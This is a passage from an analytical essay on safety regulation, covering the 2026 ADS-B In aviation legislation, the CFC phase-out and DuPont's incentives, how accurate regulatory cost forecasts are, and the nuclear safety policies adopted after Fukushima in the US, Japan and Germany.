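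Owners of small planes also worried that others would use the broadcasts for purposes such as charging airport fees. Walsh (2026) reports in *House Passes ALERT Act* that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association praised the bill for limiting use of the data to safety and airspace efficiency. The owners' concern is reasonable, but as Homendy pointed out, Congress could address it without giving up the equipment.

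The victims' families refused to support the ALERT Act without a clear mandate. The version the House passed on 14 April, by 396 votes to 10, included one: virtually all aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In by 31 December 2031. DLA Piper's *The ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act* (2026) describes this as the most significant change in the bill.

Negotiators from the two chambers settled the civilian terms in November and the military ones on 7 December. Their compromise keeps the 2031 deadline. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that military aircraft could no longer switch off their broadcasts on routine or training flights, and that the FAA would have to review helicopter routes nationwide. Larger aircraft would need built-in systems, while smaller ones might be able to use portable receivers. As of 9 December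 2026, Congress had not yet voted on the compromise, and congressional leaders expected to pass it alongside a government funding bill, according to Corry (2026) in *USA lawmakers push ADS-B In collision-avoidance mandate toward 2031*.

Both cases support Birkland's account, since legislators took up an already available remedy after a crash. But the speed of the response had little to do with how good the remedy was. Congress took 34 days to impose the train control rule, whose estimated costs were about 20 times its benefits, while the collision alert requirement, which appears to be far better value, was still unfinished 22 months after 67 people died. Focusing events help proposals that are ready and face no determined opponents in Congress at the time, including some whose costs exceed their benefits.

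### Rules that came first

Governments have sometimes acted before anyone died. In 1978 American regulators banned CFCs in most spray cans on the basis of a theory. British regulators set Concorde's safety target before it carried passengers. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health restricted how laboratories it funded could join genes from different species, although nobody had fallen ill from such experiments. In 1998, while Amtrak was upgrading the line between Washington and Boston for faster trains, the railroad regulator ordered it to install an early form of positive train control on parts of the route. Eight people died in 2015 when a train derailed at a curve in Philadelphia on the same line, where the system did not yet protect trains approaching from that direction.

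In each of these cases, officials rather than legislators made the specific decision, at a time when the people affected were changing their practices anyway or could do so cheaply. Makers of spray cans had substitutes, Concorde's designers could still alter the design, and Amtrak was already rebuilding. Biologists had themselves asked for caution, and they depended on the agency for money. None of this was true of the freight railroads in 2008, which had to fit new equipment to thousands of working locomotives.

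The Montreal Protocol is a bigger exception. Governments accepted costs that the EPA estimated at tens of billions of dollars for the United States alone, before anyone had shown that thinner ozone had harmed people. The Antarctic ozone hole was a focusing event of a kind, but it had no victims. Unlike the other early rules, the treaty had estimated benefits about 100 times the costs of its first step, and its members could revise its limits as the science improved.

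Examples like these are easy to overlook because a rule that works from the start leaves no event like the Chatsworth collision for people to remember. The claim that safety rules always follow a disaster therefore rests partly on which rules people can recall. Still, governments seem to rarely impose heavy costs on existing businesses before any harm is visible, and the ozone treaty is the only clear example here.

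### When the first disaster may be the worst

Waiting for a disaster is a tolerable way to learn about a danger that causes frequent accidents of modest scale. The people in the first crash die, but a rule adopted afterward can protect everyone who would have died in later crashes. If the danger is rare, there may be no later disasters for the rule to prevent.

In the example of the five chemical plants, the expected toll without a rule is 300 deaths over 30 years. If the government imposes a perfect rule on the day of the first accident, the rule can prevent only later ones. Two accidents within 30 years are so unlikely that the rule prevents only about 4 of the 300 expected deaths. It prevents even fewer if it takes twelve years to carry out, as positive train control did, and none if the first disaster is one from which society can't recover.

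So it matters whether smaller warnings come before a disaster. They do with train accidents, and they did in the airspace over Washington. But two months after nine people died at Graniteville, the railroad regulator still left train control voluntary, and after an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter, the FAA didn't follow advice to move or remove the helicopter route. A society that relies on warnings has to decide beforehand which ones require action, because officials who consider them one at a time can always treat each as tolerable.

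A disaster abroad is sometimes enough to prompt regulation at home. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that their products worked, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, nearly all of them in other countries. The United States could learn from a disaster it had largely escaped, but no country could do so if a catastrophe reached all of them at once.

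## Who paid, and whether the forecasts of cost were right

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. It supported the Montreal Protocol, even though a treaty to cut CFC production could be expected to hurt it more than almost any other company. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out.

Forecasts of companies' losses under rules of this kind can be wrong, and the companies may not bear those losses themselves. People arguing about such rules usually overlook both possibilities.

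### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont at first fought restrictions on CFCs. In the 1970s it asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research, and promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). It also warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

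The American ban on CFC sprays was easy for shoppers and most makers of spray cans, but it hurt American chemical companies. European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, while DuPont and its American rivals lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. They had more factories than they needed, and the price of CFCs, after inflation, stayed flat for over a decade. DuPont's chemists had found possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete, and the company stopped funding the research.

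In June 1986 two DuPont scientists reviewed the ozone models and concluded that rising CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Management agreed that production should not grow, and in September the company publicly announced its support for international limits.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont also saw the substitutes as a better business. It expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. Nobody would pay that much while CFCs were freely available, but a worldwide limit would create a market. Few companies could compete, because the substitutes were hard to make and required hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. Customers would put up little resistance because the CFC in a new refrigerator was a small part of its price. An international rule, unlike the spray can ban, would also bind European producers.

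DuPont's managers gave a different account. One testified to Congress that in the week of March 1988 when the company decided to stop making CFCs altogether, nobody discussed the effect on profits. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had committed itself to substitutes two years earlier, so the subject hardly needed discussing. But even in 1986 there were both scientific and commercial reasons to switch, so the timing can't show which mattered more. DuPont also expected strict American rules if there was no treaty, and may have preferred a treaty because it would do the company less harm. It wanted 20 to 30 years to make the change, while the EPA wanted it done in ten.

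The evidence that DuPont expected to gain is fairly good, but Maxwell and Briscoe give no figure for what it earned, and some of its plans went badly. Electronics companies had bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs to clean circuit boards. They switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to do without cleaning rather than wait for DuPont's replacement. Congress also restricted HCFCs, a group of substitutes that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40 percent of the old demand for CFCs. The clearest losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, that could not make the substitutes.

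DuPont only partly fits Melnick's view of bootleggers as junior partners. The company didn't start the policy, but once industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, opponents of a phase-out lost their best argument.

### Free permits and the tax on CFCs

To carry out the treaty, the EPA gave companies free tradable permits in proportion to their 1986 business. DuPont received 46 percent of the American CFC allowance, and the five domestic producers together received 96 percent.

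A limit on production can make the producers richer. Suppose a company makes 100 million pounds of a chemical a year at 50 cents a pound and sells it for 60 cents, for a profit of $10 million. The government then halves what every producer may make, and buyers competing for the smaller supply push the price to $1.60. The company now sells 50 million pounds at a profit of $1.10 a pound, or $55 million. Its customers pay for the extra profit through the higher price.

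In *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), economists at the Federal Trade Commission warned the EPA about this windfall. They thought it would slow the search for substitutes, because a producer that found a good one would lower the value of its own permits. They said a profitable substitute could attract investment without the windfall, although some people argued that producers needed the money to develop one. They admitted they didn't know how large the windfall would be, since it would shrink if buyers readily gave up CFCs when the price rose.

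Their remedy was to auction the permits. The EPA was also considering a fee, but setting it correctly would have required knowing each producer's costs, and the producers would have had a strong incentive to misreport them.

Congress chose a tax, which Lieberman (1994), in *The High Cost of Cool*, traces to the budget act of 1989. He gives the rate as $4.35 a pound in 1994 and $5.35 in 1995. The tax was meant to stop the industry from keeping the profits that scarcity created, according to *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021). In the invented example, a tax of $1 a pound would leave the price at $1.60, because the limit on supply has already pushed the price as high as buyers will pay for that quantity. The company's profit would fall from $55 million to $5 million, and the government would collect the other $50 million.

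The actual tax probably captured much of the windfall but not all of it. Lieberman found that the common CFC refrigerants, which had sold for less than $1 a pound wholesale, cost $8 to $10 in 1994. Customers paid the whole increase, and the tax accounts for roughly half of it. Producers and dealers presumably kept much of the rest, though Lieberman's prices come from an informal survey of three wholesalers.

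### What giving up CFCs cost

Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, forecast that the phase-out would cost Americans between $44.5 billion and $99.4 billion from 1994 to 2003 for refrigeration and air conditioning alone.

| | Forecast cost, 1994–2003 |
|---|---|
| Car and truck air conditioners | $28.0–42.0 billion |
| Extra electricity | $0–32.1 billion |
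| Home refrigerators | $4.0–8.0 billion |
| Shop and restaurant refrigeration | $3.0–5.4 billion |
| Chillers that cool large buildings | $4.4–5.0 billion |
| HCFCs and equipment that uses them | $5.1–6.9 billion |

The figure for vehicles assumes that 140 million of them would each need two more services, at $100 to $150 above the old price. A vehicle might need three pounds of refrigerant, so up to $16 of the increase was tax. The tax moved money from drivers to the government and was not a cost to the country as a whole.

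The electricity figure is the least certain. Government and industry studies had found that the new equipment used little or no more power than the old. Lieberman fairly objected that new equipment designed for CFCs would have been even more efficient, but nobody was building such equipment any more. He also made a mistake in at least one smaller item. He put the cost to 200,000 florists, pharmacies and similar businesses at $250 to $500 each, which comes to $50 million to $100 million, but he entered it as $0.5 billion to $1 billion. He left out foam, solvents and the chance that the new machines would wear out sooner, which would have raised his total.

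Other forecasts were much lower. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put the American cost at about $2 billion a year for all uses of CFCs. Lieberman's range works out to $4.5 billion to $9.9 billion a year for cooling alone. Part of the gap arises because the National Academies' figure excludes taxes and the cost of scrapping equipment early.

The best later measurements come from the price of CFCs. A company will replace a kilogram of CFCs if doing so costs less than the market price, so the price roughly equals the cost of giving up one more kilogram. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared actual prices with two sets of forecasts. The forecasts from May 1986, before the treaty, were far too high for the two main CFCs and slightly too low for the one used on circuit boards. The forecasts from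 August 1988 were too low because the treaty's members brought the deadline forward, and companies had to change before the cheapest methods were ready.

These prices can't confirm or refute Lieberman's total, which is mostly the cost of repairs and new equipment. Maxwell and Briscoe reported in 1997 that CFC use had fallen faster than DuPont expected and that expensive substitutes had not been a serious obstacle. A year later, Lieberman still maintained that the costs had been substantial and were continuing. The evidence tends to support the lower forecasts, but it is too incomplete to establish a total cost. Even the top of Lieberman's range is less than 3 percent of the benefits the EPA had forecast for the treaty.

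### The falling price of inerting

The error in the forecast cost of protecting aircraft fuel tanks from explosion was large enough to affect whether there was a rule. Claims Journal reported in July 2008 that early estimates were as high as $36 billion. The FAA's first estimate for a system carried on the aircraft was about $20 billion. By 2008 its estimate was about $1 billion, of which, according to Flight International, $435 million was for existing aircraft.

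The estimates fell mainly because the FAA's engineers had developed a cheaper system. Discounting and narrower coverage, which left out most wing tanks, may also explain some of the fall. Both the early and the late figures are forecasts, so they are evidence that the FAA revised its estimate, but not of what airlines eventually paid.

Most of the fall in the cost of inerting came before the rule, and government engineers did much of the work, so this case does not fit the common claim that regulation forces companies to innovate. If the FAA had judged inerting at a cost of $20 billion, the benefits it later calculated would have covered about 3% of that. A regulator that treats an early estimate as final may therefore drop a measure that a modest research programme would have made far cheaper.

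### How often forecasts are wrong

People remember the ozone and fuel tank cases partly because the cost estimates changed so much. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) looked for every rule that had both a regulator's cost forecast and a detailed later study of the actual cost. They found 28, mostly American rules on pollution or workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 and too low for 3.

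For rules from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules achieved less than expected. Sometimes there was less pollution to remove than regulators had thought, and sometimes companies didn't comply. In either case, the benefits were probably smaller too.

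Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) give the details in a working paper of the same title, which covers 25 rules. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25 percent of it or within the forecast's margin of error. The table shows some of the larger errors.

| Rule | Forecast | Later estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride in factories, 1974 | $1 billion | $228–278 million | A new process removed the gas |
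| Coke ovens, three steel firms, 1976 | $91 million | $5–7 million | Firms did not fully comply |
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills were modernising anyway |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year | Analysts missed an existing substitute |
| Ban on the pesticide aldicarb, 1988 | $135 million, all crops | Perhaps over $100 million from one potato disease | Substitutes worked badly |

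Complying with the vinyl chloride rule cost less than forecast. Steel companies also spent less than forecast on the coke oven rule, but only because they left workers exposed to the emissions.

In 2014 the EPA published a review of five rules it had made between 1995 and 2005. Fraas and colleagues, two of whom work at the agency, included cases from that review in a wider one of 28 studies covering 13 EPA rules. For 10 of the 13 rules, companies complied in ways the agency had not predicted. For example, the agency expected railroads to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives within ten years to meet an emissions rule, but they rebuilt only about 6 percent. The agency also left an iron-based filter out of its analysis of arsenic in drinking water because engineers were still testing it, and many water systems then adopted it.

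But very few of the 28 studies measured a rule's total cost. The EPA's forecast of the total cost of cutting sulphur emissions was fairly close, even though power companies used different methods from those it had expected.

### Simpson's doubts

R. David Simpson, an economist at the EPA, thinks people have read too much into these comparisons. In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), he points out that a forecaster can be right on average and still be too high most of the time. If nine rules in ten cost $80 million and the tenth costs $280 million, the average is $100 million, and someone who forecasts $100 million every time will be too high for nine rules out of ten.

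Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can make unbiased forecasts look too high. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, and the regulator forecasts the average, $100 million. The forecast will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it. Those ratios average 1.33, as if the regulator had overestimated by a third.

Simpson instead fitted a straight line relating cost forecasts to later estimates for 18 American, Canadian, Dutch and British rules, only one of which came from the EPA. If the forecasts were unbiased, the line should pass through zero with a slope of 1. The slope was 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, so he could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. But the result is also compatible with slopes from about 0.77 to 1.13, so the test could easily miss a moderate bias.

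He also found that forecasts can be far off in either direction, which is more useful to someone deciding on a rule. One rule cost nearly five times its forecast, and another cost about an eleventh. He writes that the problem with such forecasts may be less that they are biased than "that they are bad".

A regulator should therefore check whether a large error in the cost estimate would change the decision, rather than cut every estimate in half. If the rule for the five chemical companies cost $500 million instead of $1 billion, the yearly chance of an accident needed to justify it would drop from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. The fuel tank rule would have broken even at a cost about a third below the forecast, which is an ordinary error. Train control would have broken even only if the forecast was about twenty times the true cost, a larger error than any in Simpson's sample.

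### Why forecasts run high or low

Innovation is the usual explanation for cost forecasts that turn out too high. In 1986 nobody could manufacture HFC-134a commercially, but by the mid-1990s it was the standard refrigerant in new American cars. Regulators often can't count on such discoveries, because they may have to show a court that companies can comply using equipment that already exists. Companies then use that equipment only if they find nothing cheaper.

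Regulators also get much of their information from the companies they regulate, which have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Simpson describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges that compared cost forecasts for 12 rules, mostly made by industry, with later figures. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. Companies can overestimate without being dishonest. A manager estimating the cost of a rule that may never pass will probably use the price of standard equipment, since it makes little sense to pay engineers to look for something better. And if a regulator's estimate is too low, the companies complain until it changes, while nobody has much reason to complain about one that is too high.

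Supporters of regulation can also exaggerate how far forecasts overestimated costs. Before Congress acted on acid rain in 1990, some in industry predicted that removing a ton of sulphur dioxide would cost as much as $1,500. Permits later sold for about $150, and environmentalists cited the difference as proof that regulators overestimate costs. Harrington and colleagues report that a fairer comparison is a forecast of $250 against an actual price of about $125. Part of that saving came from railroad deregulation, which made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport.

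Cost forecasts tend to be too low when they rely on technology that doesn't work yet. In 2010 the EPA expected refiners to meet part of a renewable fuel requirement with ethanol made from grasses and farm waste. It forecast that the switch would save money because it expected petrol to cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022. Producers made much less of the new ethanol than planned, petrol and ethanol prices stayed close together, and refiners had to use more biodiesel and imported ethanol.

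Forecasts also omit costs that are hard to attribute to a single rule, such as managers' time and investments companies never make. In models of the whole economy, these indirect effects raise the long-run cost of environmental regulation to 30 to 50 percent above what companies spend on compliance, though Harrington and colleagues note that nobody has tested such models against real outcomes.

Governments usually underestimate the cost of things they build or buy themselves, such as weapons and railways. Harrington and colleagues suggest that this is because the agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead. The companies that supply cost figures for a safety rule, by contrast, usually want to stop it. So whether a forecast is too high or too low may depend on what the people supplying the figures want, and a company that expects to profit from a rule has a reason to understate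 its cost.

### Who pays in the end

Lieberman expected consumers to pay the entire cost of the phase-out for cooling equipment, at $445 to $994 per household over ten years. He meant this as a criticism of the policy. But if he was right, producers passed the cost on to everyone who owned a refrigerator or an air-conditioned car, so it was not concentrated in the end.

Companies can pass on a cost most easily when all their competitors face it too and customers have no good substitute. The ban on CFCs in spray cans applied only in America, and customers had cheap alternatives, so DuPont and the other producers lost sales and could not raise prices. The Montreal Protocol later limited every major producer, and the price of CFCs rose severalfold.

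If the five chemical companies could pass on their entire cost, each resident would pay $10. If foreign plants outside the rule could undercut them, shareholders would lose money instead, and workers would lose their jobs if the plants closed. People living near American plants would breathe cleaner air, but some of the work and the pollution would move abroad. Harrington and colleagues cite early signs that an EPA rule on coke ovens contributed to a rise in coke imports. They think that environmental rules in general have eliminated few jobs, but a closure could still badly hurt a town that depends on one plant.

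Besides producers and the public, businesses that own equipment a rule makes obsolete also pay. Lieberman estimated that a typical supermarket would have to spend $45,000 converting its refrigeration, and the owner of a large building $120,000 or more on a new chiller. They could recover some of this through higher prices and rents, but a shop with older equipment than its rivals would find that harder.

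The politics also change when firms can pass costs on. Free CFC permits were closer to Wilson's client politics than to his entrepreneurial politics, because many people paid a little and a few companies gained. Consumers had no more reason to organise against higher refrigerant prices than for the ozone layer. Lieberman complained that during the debate hardly anyone had considered what consumers would pay.

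## Nuclear power: when preventing one danger raised another

Higher electricity prices can kill people who respond by heating their homes less, whereas higher refrigerant prices were mostly a nuisance to buyers.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. American regulators responded by ordering new equipment for some U.S. reactors, which kept running. Japan shut down all its reactors, and Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity. Economists have since attributed deaths from cold to Japan's shutdown and deaths from air pollution to Germany's.

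### Adequate protection and the backfit rule

The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make sure that reactors give the public "adequate protection". In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), Judge Abner Mikva of the D.C. Circuit explained that the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires without considering cost, and must then impose it on every plant whatever the expense. But adequate protection doesn't have to eliminate all risk, and the Act also allows the NRC to demand more. When it does, it may weigh costs against benefits as strictly as it likes.

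The case concerned *backfits*, which are changes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) orders to reactors it has already licensed. A 1970 rule allowed a backfit if it would provide "substantial, additional protection", and critics later attacked the rule for opposite reasons. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the rule had not led regulators to check systematically whether older plants needed improvement. An NRC task force complained in 1985 that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might have made some plants less safe. GAO auditors wanted senior officials to approve each backfit based on a documented analysis.

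The Commission tightened the rule that year. It would now order a backfit only if the change substantially increased safety and the increase justified the cost. Its staff had to consider nine factors, including radiation doses to workers, the cost of taking the plant out of service and the chance that added complexity would create danger. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sued, arguing that the Act never lets the Commission consider cost. The D.C. Circuit disagreed but struck down the rule because it could be read to let the Commission consider cost when revising its view of what adequate protection required. The Commission removed that ambiguity in 1988, and the court upheld the new version the next year, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

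The law therefore combines a safety standard that ignores cost with ordinary cost-benefit analysis for anything beyond it. A plant can provide adequate protection and still have a small chance of a terrible accident, so the standard isn't maximin. The price of a new pump doesn't matter if the Commission considers the pump necessary for adequate protection, but it may rule out the same pump if the Commission considers it an improvement beyond that. The Act sets no numerical threshold between the two categories.

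### Filtered vents

Thirty-one American reactors were similar in design to those that melted down at Fukushima. A shell called the containment surrounds each reactor to keep radioactive material in, but in these designs it is fairly small. If the fuel melts, steam and hydrogen build up inside and may burst the shell unless operators open a vent. At Fukushima, operators struggled to open the vents, and hydrogen escaped into the reactor buildings and exploded. Venting also releases radioactive gas, but a filter, typically a tank of water through which the gas bubbles, can trap most of the radioactive particles first.

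In March 2012 the Commission ordered the owners of these reactors to install reliable vents. It classed the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so they didn't have to pass a cost test. In November its staff set out four options for going further:

- Leave the order as it was.
- Require vents that would still work after the fuel had melted, at about $2.0 million per plant.
- Require vents with filters, at about $16.1 million per plant.
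- Develop a broader strategy for confining radioactive material.

The NRC staff recommended the filters, which would have cost about $500 million for all 31 reactors. They acknowledged that the benefits they could measure alone did not justify the expense.

To value those benefits, the staff estimated how much radiation the public would avoid, measured in person-rem (the sum of everyone's dose). NRC guidance valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000, which corresponded to about $3 million per life, a third of the figure that Viscusi and Zeckhauser gave in the same year. Using their figure would have roughly tripled the estimated health benefit, but it would not have changed the value of the land and property that a filter might save from contamination.

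A break-even calculation shows why the filter was hard to justify. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-50,000 chance of a meltdown each year and will run for another 20 years. The filter costs $14.1 million more than the vent alone, so at a 3 percent discount rate, it breaks even only if it would prevent about $47 billion of harm in a meltdown. If the yearly chance is 1 in 5,000, the threshold falls to $4.7 billion. The Japanese government later estimated the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $190 billion, but that covered three melted reactors and included the cost of dismantling the plant, which no filter could have avoided.

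The staff relied on *defence in depth*, which means using several independent barriers so that people are still safe if one fails or is weaker than engineers thought. The containment is the last barrier. Estimates of the chance of a meltdown, like those for fuel tank explosions, can also miss failures nobody has foreseen. And operators might open a filtered vent sooner than an unfiltered one, because it would release much less radioactive material. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*, the staff also thought that ordering filters was the quickest option and would make owners' obligations clearest.

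*US orders its nuclear sites to upgrade vents* (Daly, 2013) reported that Japan and much of Europe required filters, while American utilities called them unnecessary and expensive. Some estimates cited by Power Magazine put the price of the equipment at $30 million or more, which would double the harm a filter had to prevent to justify its cost. Plants might also have been able to reduce the release by a similar amount using their existing systems.

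In January 2013 the commissioners asked for a list of earlier cases in which the NRC had ordered a change on qualitative grounds even though the quantitative analysis did not support it. Two months later they required the stronger vents but not the filters. They gave the staff a year to prepare the technical basis for a separate filtering rule, due by March 2017, but in August 2015 they told the staff to stop work on the rule (Kearney 2017, *Hardened Vents and Filtration*).

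According to an NRC list of past orders, the Commission had accepted defence in depth as part of the justification for the $2 million vents, but it would not accept the same argument for a cost eight times as high. That is a reasonable way to apply a cost-benefit test when some benefits have not been quantified. Still, the case against filters depended on low estimates of the chance of a meltdown, made soon after three reactors had melted down in an accident their owner had not prepared for. Someone who trusted those estimates less could reasonably have spent the $500 million.

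### Japan: the cost of cold

Japan's shutdown gave economists an unusual chance to measure the effects of higher electricity prices. Some of the country's regional power companies had depended on reactors much more than others, so when imported fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, prices rose by different amounts in different regions, and by as much as 38 percent in some.

In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) used these differences to estimate the effect on health. They found that people used less electricity where it cost more, and that this raised deaths during very cold weather. Cold strains the heart and lungs, especially in old people, and many Japanese homes have little insulation.

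The economists had gone further in a 2019 draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, concluding that higher prices had killed more people than the accident itself. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014, compared with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant. The abstract of the published version drops the comparison. The two numbers are so close that a modest error in either would reverse the conclusion. But the estimate for higher prices covered only those cities, where less than a third of Japanese people lived, and left out deaths from the extra air pollution.

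The size of the effect is uncertain. Oil and gas were expensive in those years, so the shutdown caused only part of the increase in electricity prices. The government was also urging people to save power, and some would have turned down their heating even if prices hadn't risen. Comparing regions helps with both problems because fuel prices and national campaigns affected the whole country. But it can't remove them completely if the regions that relied most on nuclear power also faced the strongest appeals to save power.

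The finding also doesn't show that Japan was wrong to shut down reactors right after the accident. Inspectors needed to know whether other plants had the same weaknesses, and a few months offline would have caused far fewer deaths than a few years. No reactor ran between September 2013 and August 2015, and most were still idle years later. The longer a reactor stays shut after inspectors have learned what they can, the harder it is to justify the shutdown as a way to learn more.

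Most of the deaths from the accident resulted from precautions against radiation. Officials hurriedly moved patients out of hospitals and nursing homes, and many died from the disruption. Some evacuation was necessary, because nobody knew at first how much radiation would escape. But frail patients might have been much safer if they had been moved more slowly or not at all.

### Germany: the cost of coal

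In 2010, Germany's government extended the lives of its seventeen reactors. After Fukushima it reversed that decision, closed eight of them within months and set closing dates for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023.

To measure the effect of Germany's nuclear phase-out, researchers need to know how much each power station would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), trained a machine learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2019. Deschenes explains in *Out of phase* (2022) that the model predicts each plant's output from electricity demand, fuel prices, wind and solar supply, and transmission limits. The three researchers ran the model with and without the closures and took the difference as the effect of the phase-out.

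Jarvis and colleagues found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. They estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that came from deaths caused by local air pollution, chiefly from burning coal. An earlier draft gave a higher estimate of $12.2 billion and 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*.

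The phase-out also reduced the expected number of accidents and the amount of nuclear waste. Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the chance or the cost of an accident to think these benefits worth the price. A rough calculation supports this. By the end of 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had two accidents with very large radioactive releases, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten reactors that Germany had closed by 2018 would have had one such accident about every 750 years. To justify the phase-out's cost of €3 billion a year, preventing that accident would have to be worth about €2.3 trillion, more than ten times the Japanese government's estimate of the cost of Fukushima. Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, but even if the true rate were three times as high, preventing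 one would have to be worth €750 billion.

That comparison probably makes the phase-out look better than it should, because the Chernobyl reactor had a dangerous design that Germany never used. But Germany is densely populated, and an accident upwind of a large city could do much more damage than Fukushima did. An official who feared such an accident above all, and who weighed the worst case as heavily as maximin requires, could still have closed the reactors. The official would then have accepted the deaths from coal to remove a worst case that was already very unlikely.

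In a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites, 81 percent of Germans supported the policy. He points out that many remembered the fear after Chernobyl, while nobody can trace a particular death from lung or heart disease to a particular coal plant. Because the deaths can't be traced, it was also hard for the people harmed to organise. The four power companies that owned the reactors had no such difficulty and took the government to court. In 2021 they agreed to accept about €2.4 billion in compensation, less than the lowest estimate of what the phase-out cost the public in a single year.

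The phase-out may have helped build political backing for wind and solar power, as some of its supporters argue, but the new wind farms could have replaced coal plants instead of reactors. In *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, Kharecha and Sato estimated that if Japan and Germany had cut back coal rather than nuclear power after Fukushima, they would have prevented about 28,000 early deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017. The estimate shows how much the order of closing power stations mattered, but it is larger than an estimate for the nuclear closures alone would be, because it assumes an alternative that neither government was considering.

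The experience of both countries is evidence against closing working reactors for years while coal and gas plants replace their output, but not against rules that make reactors safer while they keep running. Installing filters on all 31 American reactors would have had a one-time cost about equal to that of two months of the German phase-out at the lowest estimate, and it wouldn't have required burning more coal.

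### Whether safety rules made reactors unaffordable

A safety rule can have the same effect as closing a reactor if it makes new reactors so expensive that utilities build coal plants instead. American reactors ordered in the late 1960s cost far less, after inflation, than those finished in the 1980s, and utilities cancelled about a hundred orders. Kharecha and the climate scientist James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971. The cancelled reactors could have prevented more if they had replaced coal plants. If regulation was responsible for the higher costs and cancellations, it may have caused many more deaths than Germany's phase-out.

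The physicist Bernard Cohen made the best-known case against the regulators in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He reported that during the 1970s new requirements increased the steel in a plant of a given size by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent, the piping by 50 percent and the electrical cable by 36 percent. By his estimate, regulation quadrupled the cost of a plant after adjusting for inflation. Much of the added cost came from requirements that changed during construction, which forced workers to tear out what they had just installed.

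A new rule could cost a utility more through delay than through the equipment it required. Suppose a utility has borrowed $2 billion at 10 percent interest for a half-built plant, and a new rule adds $20 million of equipment and delays completion by two years. Interest during the delay comes to $420 million. The regulator might have compared the rule's benefits with only the $20 million. The 1985 backfit rule addressed this by including the cost of construction delays among its nine factors, but by then most of the plants were finished or cancelled.

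The example also shows why it is hard to assign blame. At 3 percent interest, the same delay would have cost about $122 million, and interest rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s were exceptionally high. Demand for electricity was also growing much more slowly than utilities had forecast, so some slowed construction by choice. Early prices were also misleadingly low, because manufacturers had sold several of the first plants at a fixed price and lost large sums on them.

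Later research has tended to attribute less of the rise in costs to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) divides the cost of American plants into individual items and traces what changed in each. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering services and the supervision of workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers on recent projects installed material up to 13 times more slowly than the industry expected.

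Regulation was still responsible for some of the soft costs. A site needs more engineers and supervisors if inspectors demand more paperwork or if a design keeps changing. A project's accounts can show the total hours of supervision, but often not how many of those hours stable rules would have saved.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that construction costs rose much less in several other countries than in America, and that in South Korea they fell. Korea built the same few designs repeatedly with experienced crews. Critics objected that the comparison left out interest during construction and that the industry had supplied the Korean figures. But if the general pattern is right, a country can have both strict safety rules and affordable reactors as long as the designs and the rules don't keep changing.

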